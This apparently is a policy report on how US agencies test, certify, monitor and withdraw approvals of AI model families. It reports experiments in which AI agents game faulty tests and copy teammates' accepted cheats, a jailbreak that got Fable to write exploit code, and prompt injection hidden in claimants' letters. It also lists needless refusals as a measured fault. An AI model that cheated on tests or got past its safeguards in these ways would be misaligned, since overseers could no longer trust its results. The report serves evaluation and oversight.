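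That account is incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed too. Musk complained on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which is a criticism of the model. Both explanations can be true, because a model with firmer training might have resisted the same instructions. But xAI sells the model, so it had a reason to prefer the explanation that did not blame the model.

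Whichever explanation is right, a test of Grok with its ordinary instructions could have missed the behaviour. GSA's plan to test Grok with a deliberately bad system prompt covers part of this risk, but an instruction can cause trouble without looking bad. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty. The agents could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault. Some cheated by writing code that passed it, which the instructions forbade. With no mention of how the marking worked, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When Vaid added a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. That sentence only described the marking, and an agency could easily write something similar, such as "letters that pass the format check go out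 the same day".

### Documents, tools, filters and hosts

A model can copy whatever its documents contain. When Vaid showed agents code containing a working cheat, without saying where it came from, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 agents who weren't shown it. The size of the increase is uncertain with groups that small, but its direction fits Grok's behaviour after it began to draw on extremist posts. A model that searches a government archive for examples may repeat the out-of-date rules and badly written letters it holds.

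Tools affect both what a model can do and how much harm a mistake causes. Epoch AI's new software for SWE-bench Verified raised scores without any change to the models. A wrong payment figure from a model that can only write text has no effect until somebody acts on it, but a model that can also use the payment system may pay the wrong amount the same afternoon.

Filters can change which model answers. A public health agency whose ordinary questions often set off Fable 5.2's biology filter would get many of its answers from Opus 5, a model it did not choose. Removing filters carries the opposite risk, as GSA found with Grok.

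A change of host can alter the answers too, through compressed weights or misrouted requests.

Vaid ran controlled experiments on instructions and examples, but the evidence on filters and hosts comes mostly from incidents and companies' own descriptions. An agency can't use this evidence to predict how much its own additions will change a score, so it has to measure the effect.

### Agents that see each other's work

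Agencies are starting to use several agents on one job, such as one that drafts and one that checks. Vaid put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's work, where code that passed the tests was labeled "accepted". GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

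Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

Luna and Terra belong to the same family, but their cheating rates were 38 points apart after one accepted cheat. An official who had tested only Terra would have badly underestimated how often Luna cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites work in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the developer's name is also a poor guide to whether a model will cheat.

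An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. After seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", 59 of 172 agents cheated. Warnings worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

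The habit also carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. An agency can apply this finding with little effort by starting a new session for each case and keeping rejected drafts out of the shared record.

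All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the 94% figure is not an estimate for office work. It does show that a model's score when working alone can be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a team. A fixed suite that tests one agent at a time can't detect the difference.

### Good scores and poor results

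The people who use a model are also part of the deployment. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do. On their own, the three language models in the study identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group that used their usual sources. One reason was that people left out details the models needed. Standard tests of medical knowledge did not predict these failures.

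METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of the passing code ready to use as it stood, because it had poor documentation, too few tests or untidy formatting.

Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may narrow these gaps. Neither study followed people through months of ordinary work. Still, they show why an agency should test the whole process, including the caseworker who types the request and the claimant who reads the result.

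### Federal rules for each use

The main US rules on government AI apply to how an agency uses AI, whichever model it picks. They are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The strictest requirements are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that a use is high-impact if it helps decide who gets benefits. An official who thinks otherwise has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

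For a high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the outcomes it expects in real use;
- write an impact assessment, which a reviewer who did not help to develop the system examines and an official signs to accept the risk;
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
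- offer the people it affects a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver unless the law or government policy prevents it.

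A family approval helps mainly with the first item. OMB tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance, so an agency can cite GSA's results instead of repeating the tests. But a general test suite can't show what will happen to people who claim a particular benefit. OMB lets an agency without access to the model's weights either send its own questions to the service or give the vendor test data and collect the results. Sending the questions itself is safer, because giving the vendor test data reveals the questions, and OMB advises agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on test data.

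M-25-21 also asks agencies to streamline approvals for uses with closely related settings and very similar risks. A rule that groups uses into families is easier to apply than one that groups models, because an agency can examine its own uses in full but can't do the same with a developer's weights.

A lot depends on whether an AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, explained how it interprets the term for hiring. The output is generally not the principal basis if an official checks the underlying record before deciding, but it is if the official approves the output without looking at the record, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts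 to clear path for more AI use* that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without counting as its principal basis. An agency that relies on this interpretation should therefore check how often its staff open the record.

### Comparing the deployment with the test

Before relying on an approval, an agency has to compare the model version, host, instructions, filters, tools and reasoning effort used in the test with those it plans to use. Where they differ, the agency can match the tested condition or test its own. If a model passed with its standard filters on, an agency that connects to it without filters has to add equivalent ones before it can use the result.

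A second memorandum, M-26-04, gives agencies a way to get some of this information. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements an executive order that requires the models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It applies to any language model an agency procures, even if the agency later modifies it, but exempts national security systems. Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a model card or similar summary, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for the system prompt's guidelines, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added.

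The optional items are the most useful for comparing a deployment with a test, and an agency that asks only for the minimum may never learn what its reseller changed. The memorandum also relies heavily on vendors' own reports. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate their own products and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. The memorandum does require agencies to give staff a way to report outputs that break the two principles. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

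### Testing the finished application

Commercial testers have started to offer assessments of finished applications. On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and certification body, launched a test for chatbots, summarising tools and systems that search an organisation's documents before answering. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the test can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant to the context or toxic, and how good the summaries are. Because the testers question the finished product, the scores reflect the customer's own data, prompts, search system and filters.

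BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes tests against defined criteria in realistic uses. The customer receives an evaluation of results, strengths and weaknesses. BSI awards a certificate and a "Mark of Trust" under a separate scheme for risk management. An agency that buys the performance test therefore has to decide for itself what score is good enough, and should do so before it sees the report.

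Germany's TÜV inspection companies plan a joint certification programme from 2027 that also examines AI systems in actual use. According to ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the police of Baden-Württemberg took part in the pilot. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's regulator IMDA, also covers applications as well as the models inside them. Outside testers add independence and skill, but they can't supply the right answers for a particular benefits programme, so the agency's own experts still have to write those.

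### Monitoring and re-running tests

USAi lets agencies repeat evaluations after they have chosen a model. Whitman's strategy for GSA describes a console on which agencies can run standard test suites, compare models' answers side by side and export the results for an audit. The dashboard also shows how likely a model is to disclose information it should not. According to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*, Whitman said GSA aims to give agencies the data and let them repeat the tests as often as they like.

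GSA has not told agencies how often to check for drift because, Whitman said, general guidance "would be kind of a platitude until we understand exactly their use case". GSA works with agencies case by case to decide how much drift would do harm. He has a point, because a fault in a tool that summarises meetings does much less harm than one in a tool that writes to claimants. GSA could still set a minimum, such as a check whenever a contractor gives notice of a model change.

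Re-runs on USAi are also limited to the model as USAi hosts it. If an agency bought the same model from a cloud company, a re-run would check a different copy, one without the agency's own instructions and documents. A standard suite can show that the model has changed, but not that the agency's rules manual is out of date.

Monitoring the deployment itself is harder. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found no settled methods and no agreed answer on how often to monitor. Several of the obstacles they list would affect almost any agency:

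- Staff often don't know the right answer to a live request, so they can't score the reply.
- Practitioners are unsure how to set the performance baseline against which to compare later results.
- People who are unhappy are more likely to fill in feedback forms, and most users ignore them.
- Some staff use AI tools on personal accounts, where the agency can't see them.
- Detailed logs make faults easier to trace but put private information at risk.

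An agency can deal with the first two by grading a random sample of real outputs every month, starting before launch. To do this, it has to keep the material. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* treats some AI drafts as "intermediary" records, which an agency may destroy once it has created the next record. An agency that destroys every draft when the final letter goes out can no longer tell which mistakes came from the model and which from the caseworker.

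### Letters from a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office adopts the approved large model to write to claimants. It does not change the weights, unlike the agency that fine-tuned the model on its case letters. After a caseworker decides a claim, the model reads the case file and the rules manual, then drafts a letter giving the decision, the reasons, the amount and the deadline for an appeal. A second agent checks the draft, and the caseworker signs it. The office sends 40,000 letters a month.

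The laboratory tested the model by itself, on the developer's service, with its standard filters and an ordinary system prompt. The office kept the filters but changed the host and the system prompt, and added documents and another agent.

| Question | What the approval settles | What it leaves open | Test that fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | What the model can do, because the weights are the same | Almost nothing for this use | None |
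| Factual errors | How often it errs on general questions | Whether it gets this programme's amounts, reasons and deadlines right | 600 closed cases with answers that experienced staff have checked |
| Bias | Its bias on the suite's own items | Whether a letter changes with the claimant's name or address | The same cases with only those details changed |
| Needless refusals | How often it refuses ordinary harmless requests | Whether it refuses to write about violence, drugs or suicide in a case file | 200 past cases of this kind |
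| Manipulation | Its resistance to the jailbreaks in the suite | Whether it obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter | Mock letters with hidden instructions |
| Host | Its scores on the developer's service | Whether the cloud copy gives similar answers | 300 public items sent to both services |
| Checking agent | Nothing | Whether either agent copies a bad draft that passed | Runs with a planted bad draft marked "accepted" |
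| Caseworkers | Nothing | Whether they notice mistakes before signing | Unannounced drafts with planted errors, which a supervisor removes before posting |
| Claimants | Nothing | Whether they understand the letter | Interviews in which claimants explain what they would do next |

The office also has to decide whether the use is high-impact. Drafting a letter may fall outside the definition, because the caseworker decides the claim. Treating the use as high-impact is still safer, because a wrong deadline could make a claimant miss an appeal and a busy caseworker may accept the model's reasons without opening the file. The table already includes most of the required work. The office could begin with a three-month pilot in one region and let claimants ask for a letter written by a person.

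Suppose the model makes no mistakes about amounts or deadlines in the 600 closed cases. By the clean-run formula, its true error rate is below 0.5% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 200 wrong letters a month. If caseworkers also catch 88 of 100 planted errors, the true share they miss could be as high as about 20%, so up to 40 wrong letters a month might reach claimants. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes the office made before it used the model. The office should therefore check 600 letters that staff wrote by hand last year. OMB also asks agencies to compare AI with their existing process.

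The office then limits the model to drafting letters about decisions that a caseworker has already made. The model may not change a payment, and it may not write about fraud penalties until the office has tested that separately. Each claim gets a new session, so that a bad draft in one case can't influence the next. If a filter blocks a case, a person writes the letter.

After launch, a supervisor re-reads 300 random letters each month, and the office investigates if five or more have a wrong amount or deadline. At an error rate of 0.5%, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years. If the rate rose to 2%, the check would have about a 72% chance of catching it within one month and a 92% chance within two. Until then, the office would send about 800 wrong letters a month. If that is too many, the supervisor can re-read 300 letters a week. An office that sent only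 400 letters a month could re-read nearly all of them, which supports Whitman's view that no single interval suits every agency.

The supervisor's sample is the office's main protection against its own changes. A vendor must give notice of a new model, but nobody sends notice when a manager adds a sentence to the standing instructions. The office should keep a dated copy of every version and rerun the closed cases before an edit goes live. It should also hold back about 150 of those cases from everyday use, so staff do not tune the instructions to the test.

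## Granting, publishing and withdrawing an approval

The benefits office could work out which tests to add because it knew the version, host, filters and system prompt that the laboratory had used. Other agencies can do the same only if the officials who approve a family publish those details. Someone also needs the authority to grant the approval and to withdraw it when the evidence no longer supports it.

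### A model certificate

The certificate below shows one way to record a family approval. It covers the large model, the small model and the compressed copy from the earlier example, along with the restricted version for vetted security teams. The names, dates and scores are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issue date | 1 March 2027 |
| Versions covered | large-2026-12-10, small-2026-12-10, large-4bit-2027-01-08 |
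| Covered for vetted security teams only | restricted-2026-12-10, which has the same weights as the large model |
| Not covered | Fine-tuned copies, other compressed copies, later versions, and aliases that may point to them |
| Tests | Suite version 3, which the central laboratory ran from 1 to 12 February 2027 |
| Test conditions | The developer's own service, an ordinary system prompt, high reasoning effort, one agent at a time |
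| Safeguards | Standard cybersecurity and biology filters, switched on for findings 2 to 5; an agency that removes them cannot rely on those findings |
| Who may rely on it | Federal agencies using a listed version on the developer's service, or on another host after sending 300 public items to both |
| Approved uses | Drafting, summarising and answering questions, where a person reviews the output |
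| Excluded uses | Decisions about people without human review; control of payments; teams of agents; any use of the small model to compare or rank people |
| Re-test triggers | Further training: all tests. Changed filters, tools, compression or reasoning effort, or a new public jailbreak: the tests it could affect. New hardware: a quick probe |
| Expiry | 12 September 2027 for finding 1; 1 March 2028 for the others |
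| Reasons and appeals | A written decision, which the developer may appeal within 30 days |

| Finding | Version tested | Result | 95% interval | Limit | Also applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help with weapons or cyberattacks, safeguards off | Restricted version | Solved 31 of 400 tasks (7.8%) | 5.1–10.4% | 12% | Large model; small model and compressed copy, which scored lower on a light benchmark |
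| 2. Jailbreaks | Small model, the worst of three in a screening test | Gave way to 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 1.8–3.8% | 5% | Large model and compressed copy |
| 3. Biased decisions | Compressed copy | Changed 12 of 1,000 answers when only a name changed (1.2%) | 0.5–1.9% | 2% | Large model |
| 4. Factual errors | Small model | Got 64 of 1,000 wrong (6.4%) | 4.9–7.9% | 8% | Large model and compressed copy |
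| 5. Needless refusals | Large model | Refused 45 of 1,000 (4.5%) | 3.2–5.8% | 5%, not met | None |

A version meets a limit only if its whole interval is below that limit. The large model needlessly refused 4.5% of harmless requests, which is under the 5% limit, but its true rate could be as high as 5.8%. The officials approve the family anyway, on condition that each agency checks refusals on its own past cases. They would be stricter about jailbreaks, because a needless refusal takes up some of a caseworker's time, whereas nobody can take back a harmful answer.

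The last column of the second table shows which versions rely on a test of another version. The laboratory tested bias only on the compressed copy of the large model. Officials extend that finding to the large model because the copy was made from its weights and the two were compared on a few hundred items. They have no such reason to extend it to the small model, which the developer pretrained separately, so the certificate bars that model from ranking people. An approval that gave only the family's name would not show that the small model lacks a bias result.

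The results for the four limits that the family met could still be misleading by chance. Each interval has about a 2.5% chance of ending below the true rate, so the chance that at least one of the four does could be as high as 10%.

Existing schemes do not publish most of these fields. GSA has published no list of tested versions, excluded uses or expiry dates. The end date in a OneGov deal applies to the price. FedRAMP certifies cloud services rather than models. NIST's AITE programme comes closest on scores, but sets no limits and approves no uses. No scheme publishes which untested versions rely on another version's result, or why. GSA does not announce failures, so a useful public register would list refusals and withdrawals as well as approvals.

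Companies will quote certificates in their advertising, so the wording matters too. A Semafor columnist doubts that anyone can certify an AI model as "safe", because people use AI in every industry and safety evaluations depend on lessons from past mistakes. A certificate that states rates, limits and excluded uses makes a narrower claim, which outsiders can check.

### Separating the tester from the judge

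In this example a central laboratory tests the models and an agency makes the decision. But the Federation of American Scientists reads the June 2026 executive order as having the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. If the standard were badly designed, nobody with the right expertise would be in a position to notice.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by MITRE, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do after a FedRAMP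 assessment. The proposal also asks NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to covered models.

The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department would choose and pay them, and the NSA is part of that department. In early 2026 the department was in open dispute with Anthropic, and an assessor working under its contract might have been reluctant to give the company a good result. Publishing the assessor's conclusion next to the agency's decision would be one protection, because outsiders could see when the two differed.

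A developer also needs a way to appeal a decision it thinks is wrong. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants every pre-release review to end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal authority. Each would come with written reasons and a right of appeal to another government authority. If the deadline passed without a decision, the company could release its model. That default protects developers from indefinite reviews, but it would be a poor rule for purchasing, because an agency can often keep using the old version while tests continue. A missed deadline at GSA should therefore not count as a pass.

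### The unpublished framework

The government finished its framework for reviewing advanced models at the end of July 2026 but has not published it. On 4 August officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people familiar with the meetings. It covers only frontier models with private weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to release.

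Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", which does not reveal what the officials found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records. It sued four federal bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, with no outside oversight. By September the government had delayed GPT-5.6 and forced two Anthropic models offline.

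*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first release, in mid-September, ran to 132 pages, nearly all redacted. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement mentioned in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index of those records. One is the seven-page framework, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

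The October letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework since. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published cyber test would show hostile states which skills the government worries about, and developers could train on it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. If the threshold were public, a developer could aim just below it. The column in Semafor argues that the review gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which is worth keeping private. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive, because it would show thieves where to look for powerful hacking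 tools before release.

These arguments apply mostly to the contents of the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide details that attackers could use, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have worked this way for decades, with the government publishing thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, and keeping its assessment methods classified. The worry that developers will aim beneath a published threshold is also a weaker reason for secrecy than it looks, because the companies best able to do so were at the August meetings. Companies that weren't invited still don't know the rules.

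The UK's AI Security Institute published a description of the Zero Energy network, the models' success rates and the cost of a run, but did not release the network. Officials could similarly publish all the fields above in a family certificate but withhold the test items and the jailbreaks that worked. They might also replace the exact score in finding 1 with a statement that the model was under the limit, because a thief could use a precise score for the unfiltered weights to judge how much the weights were worth stealing.

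### Proposals for a stronger authority

The government can currently examine a model but has no licensing power to refuse it. The heads of two AI companies want that to change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US stockbrokers under federal supervision. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google DeepMind CEO Proposes New US AI Standards Body Framework*, the industry would provide most of the money to pay for skilled staff and enough computing power. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

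Any model that reached certain benchmarks would count as "frontier-class". Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before release in the United States. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that access to the US market is the only incentive the plan offers foreign companies. Another weakness is that the companies under review, including Hassabis's own, would pay the reviewer.

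The main difficulty with model families is that ability benchmarks select the strongest members for review. A small model could avoid review despite being easier to jailbreak than larger models in its family, a pattern Pal found in Qwen and Llama. The body would also update its tests every quarter at first, so it would have to reuse some items in each update before it could apply one member's result to another released months later.

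Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June 2026 essay, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), that government officials should be able to "block or deter" the release of a frontier model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

A law of this kind would have to specify what a block covers. Suppose assessors found that the unfiltered weights behind Mythos and Fable were dangerous. A block on the weights would remove both products, even though Fable might be acceptable with its filters. A block on Mythos alone would leave the company free to sell the same weights under another name with slightly different filters. As with the car rules, the scope of a block may have to depend on the risk. Stolen weights would justify blocking every product that uses them, while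 a broken filter would justify blocking only the products that depend on it.

The voluntary system avoids this problem because it produces no verdict, but it also concentrates on the top models in each family. The column in Semafor cites reporting by Politico that the vetting would exempt lower-cost products. Anthropic has made a similar promise, offering early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. All of these arrangements would leave the cheaper models, which agencies may well use most, for somebody else to test.

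### The nineteen-day shutdown

Days after Amodei's essay, the government showed that it could already take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

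The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the method narrow and said the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic made this comparison itself, but it is specific enough for an outside laboratory to repeat.

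The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology.

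The legal dispute is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable customers receive answers but never see the weights, and according to the essay in the law review, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that access gives the technology away because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. This reply is weak, according to the essay, because the rules exclude compiled programs even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct their source code.

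Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers probably would not have needed the bill if the rules already covered remote access. One customer sued on 23 June. An agency can stop its own use of a model without relying on any of this law, because GSA's contract clause lets the government suspend use at any time.

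The order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share weights, and left every other Claude model available. This scope makes more sense if the government feared foreign access to the underlying abilities than if it was responding to a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards, because the vetted users of Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards. Commerce allowed a group of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

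The order arose from a dispute over one jailbreak, but the terms for lifting it went further and covered models that did not yet exist. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back.

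Fable 5 also came back with a new filter from Anthropic, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more coding requests that were harmless. The model's name and weights were the same on 1 July, but an agency's earlier score for needless refusals would no longer have applied.

Customers could still use other Claude models during the shutdown, so those whose software could switch models had an immediate replacement. But they had no warning, and De Mooy argues that every organisation building on frontier models now depends on something uncertain. European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European alternatives.

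### When agencies lose a whole family

The earlier exclusion of Anthropic better shows how losing a whole family affects agencies, because it covered every Claude model. President Trump announced it on 27 February 2026 and gave agencies using the technology six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, moved at once to switch it off.

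About 100 Treasury engineers were using Anthropic's products for programming. A spokesman said they moved easily to tools from OpenAI and Google and were also testing Grok, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department had built its StateChat assistant to run on several companies' models, so it could drop Claude and keep the service. NASA had two chatbots listed as using Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it was not clear whether either had a substitute ready.

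A replacement chosen quickly can be worse than the model it replaces. StateChat moved to GPT-4.1, according to a memo described in NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026), and that model was by then almost a year old. The Treasury was trying out a model that GSA had kept off its own platform. Before withdrawing a family over a modest fault, officials should therefore compare that family with what agencies will use instead.

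Agencies may not know everywhere they use a model family. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half listed at least one use of Claude or another Anthropic tool. The true share is probably higher, because agencies also use Claude through other companies' products. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used it in a security tool from Andesite AI. Before an approval is withdrawn, an agency therefore needs to ask its suppliers which models they use, because it may have only days to respond afterwards.

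In nineteen days, the benefits office would normally send about 25,000 letters. If writing one by hand takes 20 minutes, the office would need roughly 85 extra full-time staff. It could avoid this by testing a second model on its 600 closed cases in advance and repeating the test whenever that model changed. Another Claude model would have been enough in June, but only a different company's model would have helped in February. Keeping a second model ready has become cheaper because GSA's October deal with Anthropic charges for use and has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

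Officials can also limit the disruption by withdrawing only the findings that new evidence undermines. Suppose researchers discover that 9% of jailbreaks actually work on the small model on the certificate. That model loses finding 2, and so do the large model and the compressed copy, whose approval relied on its result, until somebody tests them. All the versions keep finding 1, but they would all lose it if the laboratory had mismeasured the restricted version's abilities. Sharing results across a family saves tests, but it also means that one mistake can invalidate findings for more versions.

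Officials also need to decide in advance which discoveries justify an immediate suspension. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for jailbreaks, which would score each one on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
- How easily can somebody find it?

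June's jailbreak would get mixed scores on this scale. By Anthropic's account, it gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models and worked only narrowly, so it would score low on the first two questions. But it consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it was easy to find and use. Sacks would presumably score the first question high. Using the scale would at least have shown that the two sides disagreed mainly about that question, which a laboratory could have tested in a few days by giving older models the same task. The scale still needs a rule for combining the four scores, and officials should not leave that rule entirely to companies that sell the models.

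For most other faults, the approval could end after a notice period long enough for agencies to test a replacement, perhaps 90 days. The register should give the reason in every case and list exclusions on policy grounds, like Anthropic's in February, separately from failed tests. Otherwise an agency reading it a year later could not tell whether the models had ever performed badly or which tests they would have to pass to return.
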